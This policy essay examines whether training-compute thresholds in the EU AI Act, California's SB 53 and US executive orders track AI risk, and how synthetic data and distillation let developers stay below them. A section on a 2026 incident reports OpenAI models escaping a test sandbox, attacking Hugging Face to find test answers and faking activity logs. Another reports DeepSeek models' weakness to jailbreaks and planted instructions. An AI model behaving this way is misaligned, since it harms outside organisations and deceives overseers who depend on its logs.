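There are also reasons to expect training compute to matter more again. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months while it was still a small part of the total. At that rate it soon becomes a large part, and a developer that wants much more reasoning training then needs a much larger total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Pre-training has started to improve as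 well. OpenAI's loss figures have fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and compute.

But a regulator has to compare models from different companies, where ranking by compute is least reliable. In early 2025, a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, Grok 3's, would have set its threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On Epoch AI's central estimate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been just below the threshold and DeepSeek-R1 far below it. Both scored at least as high as Grok 3 on the index, and DeepSeek had published R1's weights.

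## Does a compute figure say how dangerous a model is?

A regulator who judges a model's danger from its training compute makes two inferences. The first is from compute to what the model can do, and better methods and reasoning training have made it less reliable. The second is from what the model can do to how much harm it is likely to cause. Even a regulator who knew a model's abilities exactly could misjudge that harm, because it depends heavily on what happens after training, such as who gets to use the model and which tools they connect it to.

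### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Regulators in some industries set limits on risk directly. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

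Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them alone. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a company first decide how much extra risk it would accept, for instance how much more likely its model may make a damaging attack by cybercriminals. It would then map the ways the model could contribute to an attack and work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit. This would help it choose capability thresholds, which it would test its models against before a risky step such as a release.

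Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide whether a company may go ahead. MIRI's proposed treaty does use compute to make that decision, on the grounds that tests come only after training, when it might be too late.

### Between ability and harm

The same model can do more when it has tools or more compute to run on. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with and without tools, and found that it did much better with them. Users can also use more compute for inference, by letting a model reason for longer or by running hundreds of copies at once. None of this changes the model's training compute, which is the figure a regulator compares with a threshold.

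Safeguards also vary between models of similar ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block harmful answers. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it far easier to jailbreak DeepSeek's models, or get around their refusals, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models were also easier to hijack with instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads while working for someone else. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites these results as evidence that models below 10^26 FLOP, which California's law would not cover, can be risky. But covering them would not have fixed the weakness, because the law requires developers to describe their safeguards and sets no minimum standard for them.

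How well safeguards work depends on who has access to the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with enough chips can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and nobody can withdraw it. Two models with identical training compute can therefore pose quite different risks if only one has published weights.

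A model's danger also depends on potential victims' defences, which change over time. A model that is good at finding software flaws can do less damage once companies have used similar models to find and fix the same flaws. Heim and Koessler wrote that a compute threshold could rise as society became better at defending itself. But a single FLOP threshold covers every kind of harm, and society may learn to withstand AI-assisted hacking long before it can withstand a new pathogen.

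### Small models for biology

Newsom warned in his 2024 veto message that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. Biological models are the most plausible candidates. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for them, out of fear that they could help someone design a pathogen. Some learn to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token, but they cannot hold a conversation.

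A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $125,000 at $1.80 an hour for each H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, and a hundred of the chips can finish it in a month. Meta used about seven times as much compute to train Llama 3 8B, the smallest Llama 3 model and a modest chatbot. The government had no reason to ask Meta for safety reports on that model, but it wanted them for a model trained on biological data with the same amount of compute. A regulator can learn little from a compute figure about how dangerous a model is without also knowing what data the model was trained on.

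The Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the biological threshold but about a forty-fifth of the states' 10^26. President Trump had revoked the order a month before the release.

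Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, to reduce the chance of misuse. Another laboratory could use the same amount of compute to train a model of the same size with those genomes included, and that model would be more worrying.

Current compute thresholds mostly don't cover such models. The three state laws apply only above 10^26 FLOP, and only to models trained on broad data. The EU's 10^23 figure applies only to models that generate language, images or video, and President Trump's classified benchmark measures only hacking ability. A new biological threshold would also be flawed, because it would cover models that researchers train to study crops or design medicines. But Biden's order mainly required reports, and a regulator would need the safety-test results in those reports to tell the harmless models from the dangerous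 ones.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes this as one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company autonomously. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they targeted the company because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

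Much of the danger in the episode had little to do with the size of any training run. The filters were off. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Running that many agents takes inference compute, which none of the laws counts. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

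OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The threshold he meant seems to be the law's definition of an incident. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

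Under that definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) also lists unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Neither seems to describe the attack.

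Deception comes closest to fitting, because METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But deception counts only if it clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer could reply that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke faked logs. Snow's answer suggests the state does not read the law that way.

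In the December statement that IT之家 reported, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic instead blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold, while acknowledging that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures. The threshold may be a further reason, since the law's definitions concern frontier models and OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved. But the definition of an incident was enough by itself to exclude the attack, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report even if California had set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. With a broader definition and the 10^26 threshold, whether OpenAI had to report the attack would have depended on how much compute the models took.

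The FLOP figure may matter more for Anthropic's own models. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents in which their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports his clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. If so, those models are below California's threshold, and a broader definition of incidents would not cover them. A commenter on the post pointed out that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may be above the threshold.

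State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. But it used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, so if OpenAI's models were too small for SB 53, they were too small for SB 1047 as well.

Missing an incident like this one is a particular problem for SB 53 because lawmakers meant the law to produce evidence for later rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Even if OpenAI had reported this one, the public might not have learned about it from the report. The bill exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the legislature's summary, which the law firm Sidley reproduces.

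### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies published their report two months later, with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

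The proposals on reporting address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. The news organisation CalMatters adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of the recommendations that CalMatters lists would change the 10^26 threshold, so the new duties could still not apply to a capable model trained with less compute.

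The report also proposes another use for compute figures. Companies would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. That share would indicate how far a company has handed its research over to machines, whatever the size of any one training run. The state could cap the share if it judged the risk unacceptable. All of this needs legislation, and California's lawmakers return on 7 December.

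### Dangerous models below the threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept that FLOP are a poor measure of risk, because the threshold is only a first filter that selects models for scrutiny. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes this argument and recommends that lawmakers also include a way to update the threshold. The argument holds if most models that deserve scrutiny are above the threshold. A dangerous model below it may escape scrutiny unless the regulator has another way to reach it.

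LawAI, a legal research institute, told the experts who advised California on frontier AI policy before SB 53 that a threshold can come to cover too many models, too few, or both at once. It warned that unless someone argues for provisions to update a threshold, legislators tend to omit them, as they largely did in the final draft of SB 1047.

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, the quality and amount of its training data, its test results and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access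 to it.

These criteria cover abilities and reach, which a FLOP total doesn't measure. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the threshold, but the Commission could designate it based on its test results. This power has limits, however. The provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP doesn't automatically have to notify the Commission, so officials may have to find the model themselves. By the time 10,000 businesses have access to a model, its developer may already have published the weights. And only general-purpose models qualify, so the Commission could not designate a narrow biological model, however dangerous it was.

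The American state laws have no equivalent. If California officials learned that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP had been used in a serious attack, they could not designate it as covered by SB 53. The legislature would first have to change the definition of a frontier model.

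## How compute spent on data can escape the count

A developer can get a more capable model under a FLOP threshold by spending compute on the training data instead of on the training run. The compute in a run depends on the number of parameters and training tokens, not on the quality of those tokens. A page of spam takes as many FLOP to train on as an equally long page of careful physics, but the model learns far more from the physics. If the developer uses other models to produce more good pages, the model trained on them improves while its training run stays the same size.

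MIRI expects compute to track ability better under its proposed treaty partly because the treaty would also restrict improvements in data. The laws now in force have no such restriction.

### From one model's output to the next model's training

The developer first runs a strong model, the teacher, to produce or improve text, which is ordinary inference. The developer then discards the weaker output and trains a second model, the student, on the rest, usually mixed with text that people wrote. A count of only the FLOP in the student's training run leaves out all the earlier steps.

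The teacher can write new text, such as textbook chapters, exercises or conversations. It can also rewrite or annotate existing text, for instance by turning a muddled web page into a clear explanation. In an example from Epoch AI, a model adds the individual reasoning steps to a basic maths problem. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had models generate whole practice environments, including the tasks, tool descriptions and grading rubrics.

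A developer can also use the teacher to score documents written by people, then train the student on only the best ones. The student then sees no synthetic text, although choosing its data may have taken a lot of compute.

A developer can improve training data by checking the teacher's output and keeping only the correct answers. If a teacher solves a certain kind of hard problem once in ten attempts, running it ten times on each problem will produce about one correct solution per problem. A student trained only on those solutions may succeed more often than the teacher. Like reasoning training, this works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers.

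### The arithmetic

Training the student takes the usual six FLOP per parameter for each token. Generating a token takes only a forward pass through the teacher, so about two:

generation compute ≈ 2 × teacher's parameters × generated tokens

Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If a teacher model with 400 billion parameters wrote 5 trillion of those tokens, writing them would take another 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.3 × 10^25, over the threshold.

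That assumes the developer kept everything the teacher wrote. If it kept only one candidate in ten, the teacher had to write 50 trillion tokens, and generation took ten times as much compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes an example with the same ratio, in which a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The Commission wants the developer to count the compute for all 100, provided the data is not public, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

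| How the developer gets 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens | Training the student (FLOP) | Generating the data (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote them | 9 × 10^24 | 0 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Teacher writes them, developer keeps all | 9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Developer keeps 1 candidate in 10 | 9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^25 |
| Developer keeps 1 candidate in 23 | 9 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 |

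The training run is the same in all four rows. In the last row, the total exceeds even the American threshold, although the run itself is less than a tenth of that threshold.

Dividing generation compute by training compute gives a ratio that works for any student and teacher:

generation ÷ training ≈ (teacher's parameters ÷ student's parameters) × (share of training tokens the teacher wrote) × (candidates per token kept) ÷ 3

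With ten candidates, the ratio in the example is 4 × 1/3 × 10 ÷ 3, or about 4.4. The ratio rises in proportion to the size of the teacher, the synthetic share and the strictness of selection, so a developer that increases two of them at once can easily spend most of its compute outside the training run.

Few developers publish enough to show how high the ratio gets in practice. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher, took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget, and it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. That is less than in the second row of the table, where generation takes 44 per cent as much compute as training.

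The ratio was much higher for AlphaGo Zero, a system Google DeepMind built in 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and the refined choice became a training example. Erben and colleagues report that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the result took about 10^11. A count of the training step alone would have included about 0.2 per cent of the compute.

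Ruiloba Portilla compares AlphaGo Zero to the loop that Toby Ord described for language models, in which each model writes training data for its successor. Training compute would barely rise from one model to the next, even if the models became more capable. Outsiders cannot tell whether any company is running such a loop. Go is also unusually well suited to one, because its rules determine who won.

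### What the sum leaves out

The formula for generation covers only the tokens the teacher writes. The teacher also reads its instructions and any source text, at about the same two FLOP per parameter per token. If it rewrites 5 trillion tokens of web pages into new pages of equal length, the reading adds another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total in the table's second row rises to 1.7 × 10^25. The teacher can read a page once and write ten versions from it, so asking for ten versions does not multiply the reading compute by ten.

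Selection also uses compute. If a second model with 400 billion parameters reads all 50 trillion candidate tokens to pick the best tenth, it uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as generating them took, which brings the total to 8.9 × 10^25. A model with 10 billion parameters would need only 10^24 FLOP to do the selection, and a program that checks final answers against known ones would need almost none.

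Filtering existing text often takes little compute for the same reason. A classifier with a billion parameters could process 100 trillion tokens of web pages for 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2 per cent of the student's training run. The compute spent on data is a poor guide to how much the data improved, since a small, well-chosen filter may help more than a huge amount of mediocre generated text.

The sum also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A 400-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, four times as much as the student. The sum leaves out failed attempts to build the dataset too, and there can be many of these.

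Other simplifications make the sum too high. If the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, generation takes a tenth as much compute. A developer may also generate text once and train on it several times. With such a teacher and no discarded candidates, the example comes to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, back under the EU's threshold. With an ordinary teacher, ten candidates and a large judge, it comes to 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody could distinguish these cases using only the student's size and token count.

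### How distillation works

Distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher, is an older technique that overlaps with data generation. Ordinary pre-training scores the student only on the probability it gave to the actual next token. In the strict form of distillation, the developer also runs the teacher over the same text and trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token:

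distillation loss = −sum over all possible tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

Suppose the text reads "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "mug". Ordinary training only raises the probability the student gives to "mug". The teacher might give 50 per cent to "cup", 30 per cent to "mug" and almost nothing to "hat", and the student can learn all of that from one position. The student gets more information from each token for the same six FLOP per parameter.

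Epoch AI identifies three steps in distillation that use compute: training the teacher, running it to get the probabilities, and training the student. Policies have typically counted only the last step. In the example above, running the teacher over all 15 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the student's training, even though the teacher would generate no text.

The strict form of distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders in full. But anyone who can buy a model's answers can train a student on the text. Epoch AI calls this synthetic data and reserves "distillation" for training on the probabilities, but many people use "distillation" for both. Developers also spend compute on data in ways that neither meaning covers, such as scoring web pages, which doesn't involve training a student to imitate a teacher.

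### Four related ways under a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that let a developer improve a model without a training run above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it while President Biden's executive order was in force. The table gives their estimates and remedies.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
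|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on general data | A detectable gain from about 14.4 per cent more compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an earlier one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower |
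| Model expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model, then trains the larger one | 20 to 76 per cent less compute | Use a lower threshold, between a fifth and a half of the usual one |
| Extra inference | Lets the finished model compute for longer on each request | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

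Fine-tuning and expansion are the easiest to deal with because they involve several training runs that lead to one model, so a regulator can add the runs together. California's later definition includes fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos prefer a 15 per cent cutoff to counting everything, because Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models, most of which had probably taken very little compute.

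The rule's cutoff comes from a scaling law for pre-training, in which 14.4 per cent more compute lowers the loss by about 2 per cent. Reasoning training can add far more ability with less compute. The extra training that made OpenAI's o1 more capable was probably below the cutoff, so this rule would not have counted its compute.

Model reuse includes distillation and two similar methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, agents that have already learned a task demonstrate it to a new agent, which may outperform them. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier agent to train a new one faster than from scratch. Researchers have reported roughly tenfold savings for both.

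The same figure is less well supported for language models. Pistillo and Villalobos base it on distilled models that were up to ten times smaller than their teachers but may also be less capable. In another comparison they reproduce, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a two-and-a-half-fold reduction.

They also describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student model that stays below the threshold. Under the state laws, the company would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. But if the student's own training run was small enough, the student would not count as a frontier model, and the company would not owe a transparency report when releasing it.

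As Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, the developer pays for extra inference every time someone uses the model. Spending compute on data avoids most of this cost. The developer pays once for the teacher to do the long reasoning before the student's training starts, and the student can then give good answers with less computation. Data compute is therefore probably more attractive to a company with many customers.

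### One dataset, many models

Even with perfect records, it would be hard to say how much of the compute spent on data belongs to a particular model, because a developer can store a generated dataset, reuse it years later, or sell it. Erben and colleagues think this makes the compute more like part of creating a dataset than part of training.

Suppose the developer in the example spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on its 5 trillion selected tokens and then trains ten students of the same size on them. Adding the full amount to every student's total puts each at 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP but counts the same work ten times. Dividing it equally puts each at 1.3 × 10^25. With 41 students, an equal division would put each just under 10^25, so the developer could lower every model's total by training more models. Assigning the full amount to the first student would leave the other nine at 9 × 10^24, although they learned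 from the same text.

Some data is useful mainly for training one particular system. The positions AlphaGo Zero trained on were valuable because they matched what it could do at that moment, and they would have been much less useful for a different one. Erben and colleagues would count the compute spent generating them in full. Most training text for language models is less specific to one model. Another developer could have reused the prompts, answers and grades from Tülu 405B's preference training. Only the probabilities that a reference copy of the model gave to those answers were specific to Tülu 405B.

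The compute used to make a dataset may also belong to several companies. UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers for training models to respond better, came from 17 models, many of which are closed and have undisclosed compute. A developer that uses the dataset cannot work out how much compute it took to make. A developer that buys text from a rival's model has the same problem if it doesn't know how many parameters the model has.

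Developers may also leave out much of the text a teacher model generates, because they mix, trim and replace their sources up to the last moment before training the student. Regulators need a rule for deciding whether the discarded text was a necessary step towards the final mixture or a failed experiment, and the two are hard to distinguish.

### Why developers do it anyway

A company has good reasons to spend compute on data even if no law mentions FLOP. The main one is the cost of serving customers, since small models are cheaper and faster to run. Meta released the two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 after training them with the help of a much larger model, Behemoth, which it had not released. Epoch AI attributes this practice, which resembles the unreleased-teacher loophole, to the lower running cost of small models.

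The general trend is consistent with that explanation. Ruiloba Portilla compared models with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which give the best mix of parameters and tokens for a fixed amount of training compute. Relative to that optimum, models have shrunk by about 42 per cent a year, while developers have trained them on more and more tokens. A developer that needs more tokens for a smaller model has a clear reason to use text generated by another model.

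*Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024) points out that models can also clean up messy human writing and produce kinds of text that hardly exist otherwise. For example, people seldom write down their thinking step by step, so a small model has little such text to learn from. A stronger model can generate as much of it as the developer can afford.

Generating data with a model is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, though the estimate varies enormously with the method. The price has fallen partly because smaller models can now do what large ones used to do. If a 40-billion-parameter teacher could replace the 400-billion-parameter one, generating the ten-candidate dataset would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^25.

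Avoiding the current laws would be a weaker motive. At $1.80 an hour for each H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, the student's training run costs about $11 million, and generating ten candidates for each one kept costs about $50 million. Few companies would pay that to escape some disclosure duties unless they also wanted the better model. A strict cap on training would strengthen the motive, since spending compute on data would be one of the few legal ways left to make progress.

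Erben and colleagues expect any threshold to push developers towards methods that need less compute, which could happen without anyone deciding to evade the law. An engineer may choose a smaller student model because it is cheaper, because it avoids a legal review, or both. This is a problem for a rule that depends on the developer's purpose, such as the draft treaty's restriction on training methods designed to get around its limits. The datasets, the code and the finished model would look the same whatever the motive. An inspector would need evidence such as an internal memo that gave the threshold as the reason for the student's size.

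## How much capability compute spent on data can buy

Spending compute on data helps a developer stay under a threshold only if the finished model is better than expected for its counted FLOP. Researchers have measured that improvement many times, but they have rarely measured the compute used to produce the data. For example, Epoch AI's published estimates of training compute include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation.

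### From distillation to rewritten web pages

DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, was an early success of distillation. Its developers trained it to imitate Google's BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. But the developers needed a finished BERT, and their model was slightly worse.

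Microsoft researchers later trained small models on text that a larger model had written for the purpose. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), they trained phi-1.5 on about 20 billion tokens of new "textbook-like" text and 7 billion tokens from an earlier model's training set. Only 6 billion of these tokens, all code, were not synthetic.

*Rephrasing the Web*, a 2024 paper, used less compute to make training data by having a model rewrite web pages into clearer forms, such as questions and answers. This model can be much smaller than one that writes a textbook from memory, because it only has to preserve what the page says rather than know the subject. The rewritten text made pre-training more than three times as fast. Nvidia then rewrote about two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset. By 2025, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all reported using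 rewritten text or benefiting from it, according to Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) in *BeyondWeb*.

Epoch AI puts no figure on the compute behind Kimi K2's generated practice environments, or on how much they improved the model.

### A small model with a strong teacher

Microsoft's phi-4 was trained on much more synthetic text. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024), the model has 14 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 40 per cent were synthetic text and another 15 per cent were rewritten web pages. By the usual formula, pre-training took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

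Phi-4 beat its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 56.1 per cent to 50.6 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and by 80.4 per cent to 74.6 on competition mathematics (MATH). On many reasoning tests it matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 45 times as much training compute. It also did well on American mathematics contests held in November 2024, after Microsoft had finished collecting its training data, so leaked questions can't explain that result.

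phi-4 did less well on other tests. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it got 3 per cent right, while GPT-4o got 39.4 per cent. It also followed detailed instructions less reliably than Qwen 2.5 14B, a model of the same size. Comparing phi-4 with Llama only on reasoning tests would therefore greatly exaggerate how much general ability it gained from synthetic text.

Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's data took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the pre-training compute. The synthetic and rewritten text came to about 580 billion different tokens, and the model trained on each one more than nine times on average. By Epoch AI's estimate, generating new text for every pass would have taken more than twice as much compute as the pre-training.

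### What rewriting adds

*BeyondWeb* comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has an interest in good results. Its researchers trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 60 per cent ordinary web text and 40 per cent rewritten text. The largest model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the score of an identical model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, which is a 7.7-fold reduction. The reduction was 2.7-fold compared with a model trained on the same proportion of Nvidia's synthetic text.

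Both savings are based only on training tokens, but including the compute for rewriting would probably not reduce them by much. If a model with 8 billion parameters read and rewrote each page once, preparing the data for the shorter run would take about a quarter as much compute as the run itself, and the 7.7-fold saving would fall to about sixfold.

The choice of baseline matters more. DatologyAI rewrote a selected part of a better web collection, so some of the advantage over RedPajama came from choosing good pages. A smaller experiment with 1-billion-parameter models isolated the effect of rewriting. Models that saw the same 10 billion tokens of good web text twice averaged 45.5 per cent on 14 tests, while those that saw it once, together with a rewritten copy, averaged 49.2 per cent.

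Researchers at Hugging Face ran a broader comparison. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens and trained many small students on 21 billion tokens each. Most of the students had 1.2 billion parameters, so their average scores on 12 tests were low:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-quality web pages | 8.83 |
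| Well-filtered web pages (the DCLM collection) | 13.77 |
| Nvidia's synthetic text | 13.54 |
| Pages rewritten as tables with a question, mixed with good web pages | 17.18 |

Nvidia's rewritten text did no better here than good filtering. A better rewriting format added 3.4 points, but the gap between poor and well-filtered web pages was nearly 5 points, even though filtering takes very little compute.

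The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered either. Students trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter model did about as well as those trained on text from a 27-billion-parameter one, even when the students had 6.2 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues therefore used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write their final dataset of 486 billion tokens. This took about 14,700 H100 chip-hours, which would cost some $26,000 at $1.80 an hour. Even if the chips had run at peak speed throughout, that would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half a per cent of the EU threshold. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 24 times as many chip-hours, and the student trained on it did slightly worse than the one trained on DCLM.

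### Experiments that measured the data compute

A developer that runs out of good text can train on the same text again, but the model soon stops improving. Yu and Xiong (*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, 2026) tested whether rewritten copies work better than plain repetition. They gave models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend. A 1-billion-parameter model then rewrote that text or turned it into exercises. Yu and Xiong trained this rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for clear writing, faithfulness to the source, and text that the model being trained had not yet absorbed.

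Pre-training the 1.1-billion-parameter student took 496 chip-hours, training the rewriter took 29 and running it took 89, so data accounted for 19 per cent of the total. For the 400-million-parameter student, data accounted for 27 per cent. The share falls as the student grows because the rewriter stays the same size.

The larger of these two students learned as much from the rewritten text as it would have from 57.4 billion tokens of fresh text. Repetition was never worth more than 15.5 billion, so the rewritten text was worth 3.7 times as much. But the student had to train on 56.8 billion tokens, so each was worth about one token of fresh text. A developer with plenty of good text would have saved no training compute. The method mainly lets a developer keep using compute productively after it runs out of text.

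*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, makes a stronger claim for synthetic text. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A student with 600 million parameters trained only on SYNTH beat two students of the same design trained on web text or PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

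The comparison that the researchers describe as equal in compute counts only training. Training the student took about 840 chip-hours, and producing the final dataset took 6,145. The data therefore took over seven times as much chip time as the training, or nearly twice as much if the data's chip time is split equally among the four models that the team trained on SYNTH. Neither ratio includes the 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that supplied examples for training the generators.

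The result also depends on the tests. When the Hugging Face team trained a student on the 2025 release of SYNTH, it scored 10.03 on their scale, lower than students trained on the other three synthetic datasets they tried and well below one trained on DCLM.

Checking text can take more compute than writing it. In a post-training experiment reported in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), generating a dataset of helpful answers cost $15.56, while judging 105,882 pairs of them cost $1,052.67. The judge had 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the generator, and processed nearly eight times as many tokens. Assuming two FLOP per parameter per token, judging took about 30 times as much compute as generating. The total was still only around 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

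Chip-hours overstate the FLOP used to generate text. The Hugging Face generator produced about 9,200 tokens a second on each chip. Not counting input tokens, that is roughly 3 per cent of an H100's peak speed, whereas training usually reaches 20 to 60 per cent. The shares Yu and Xiong measured would probably be smaller if measured in FLOP.

### Whether the gains would survive at 10^25 FLOP

Almost all of these experiments are far smaller than the models the laws cover. The training compute in this table comes from the parameter formula.

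| Experiment | Largest student's training compute (FLOP) | Main gain | Data compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdin and colleagues (phi-4) | 8.4 × 10^23 | Beat its teacher in science and mathematics, but not on facts | About 25 per cent of pre-training, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8.6 × 10^21 | 2.7 to 7.7 times fewer training tokens | Left out of the savings |
| Yu and Xiong | 8.4 × 10^20 | 3.4 to 5.2 times the value of repeated text | Measured for two students: 19 and 27 per cent of all chip-hours |
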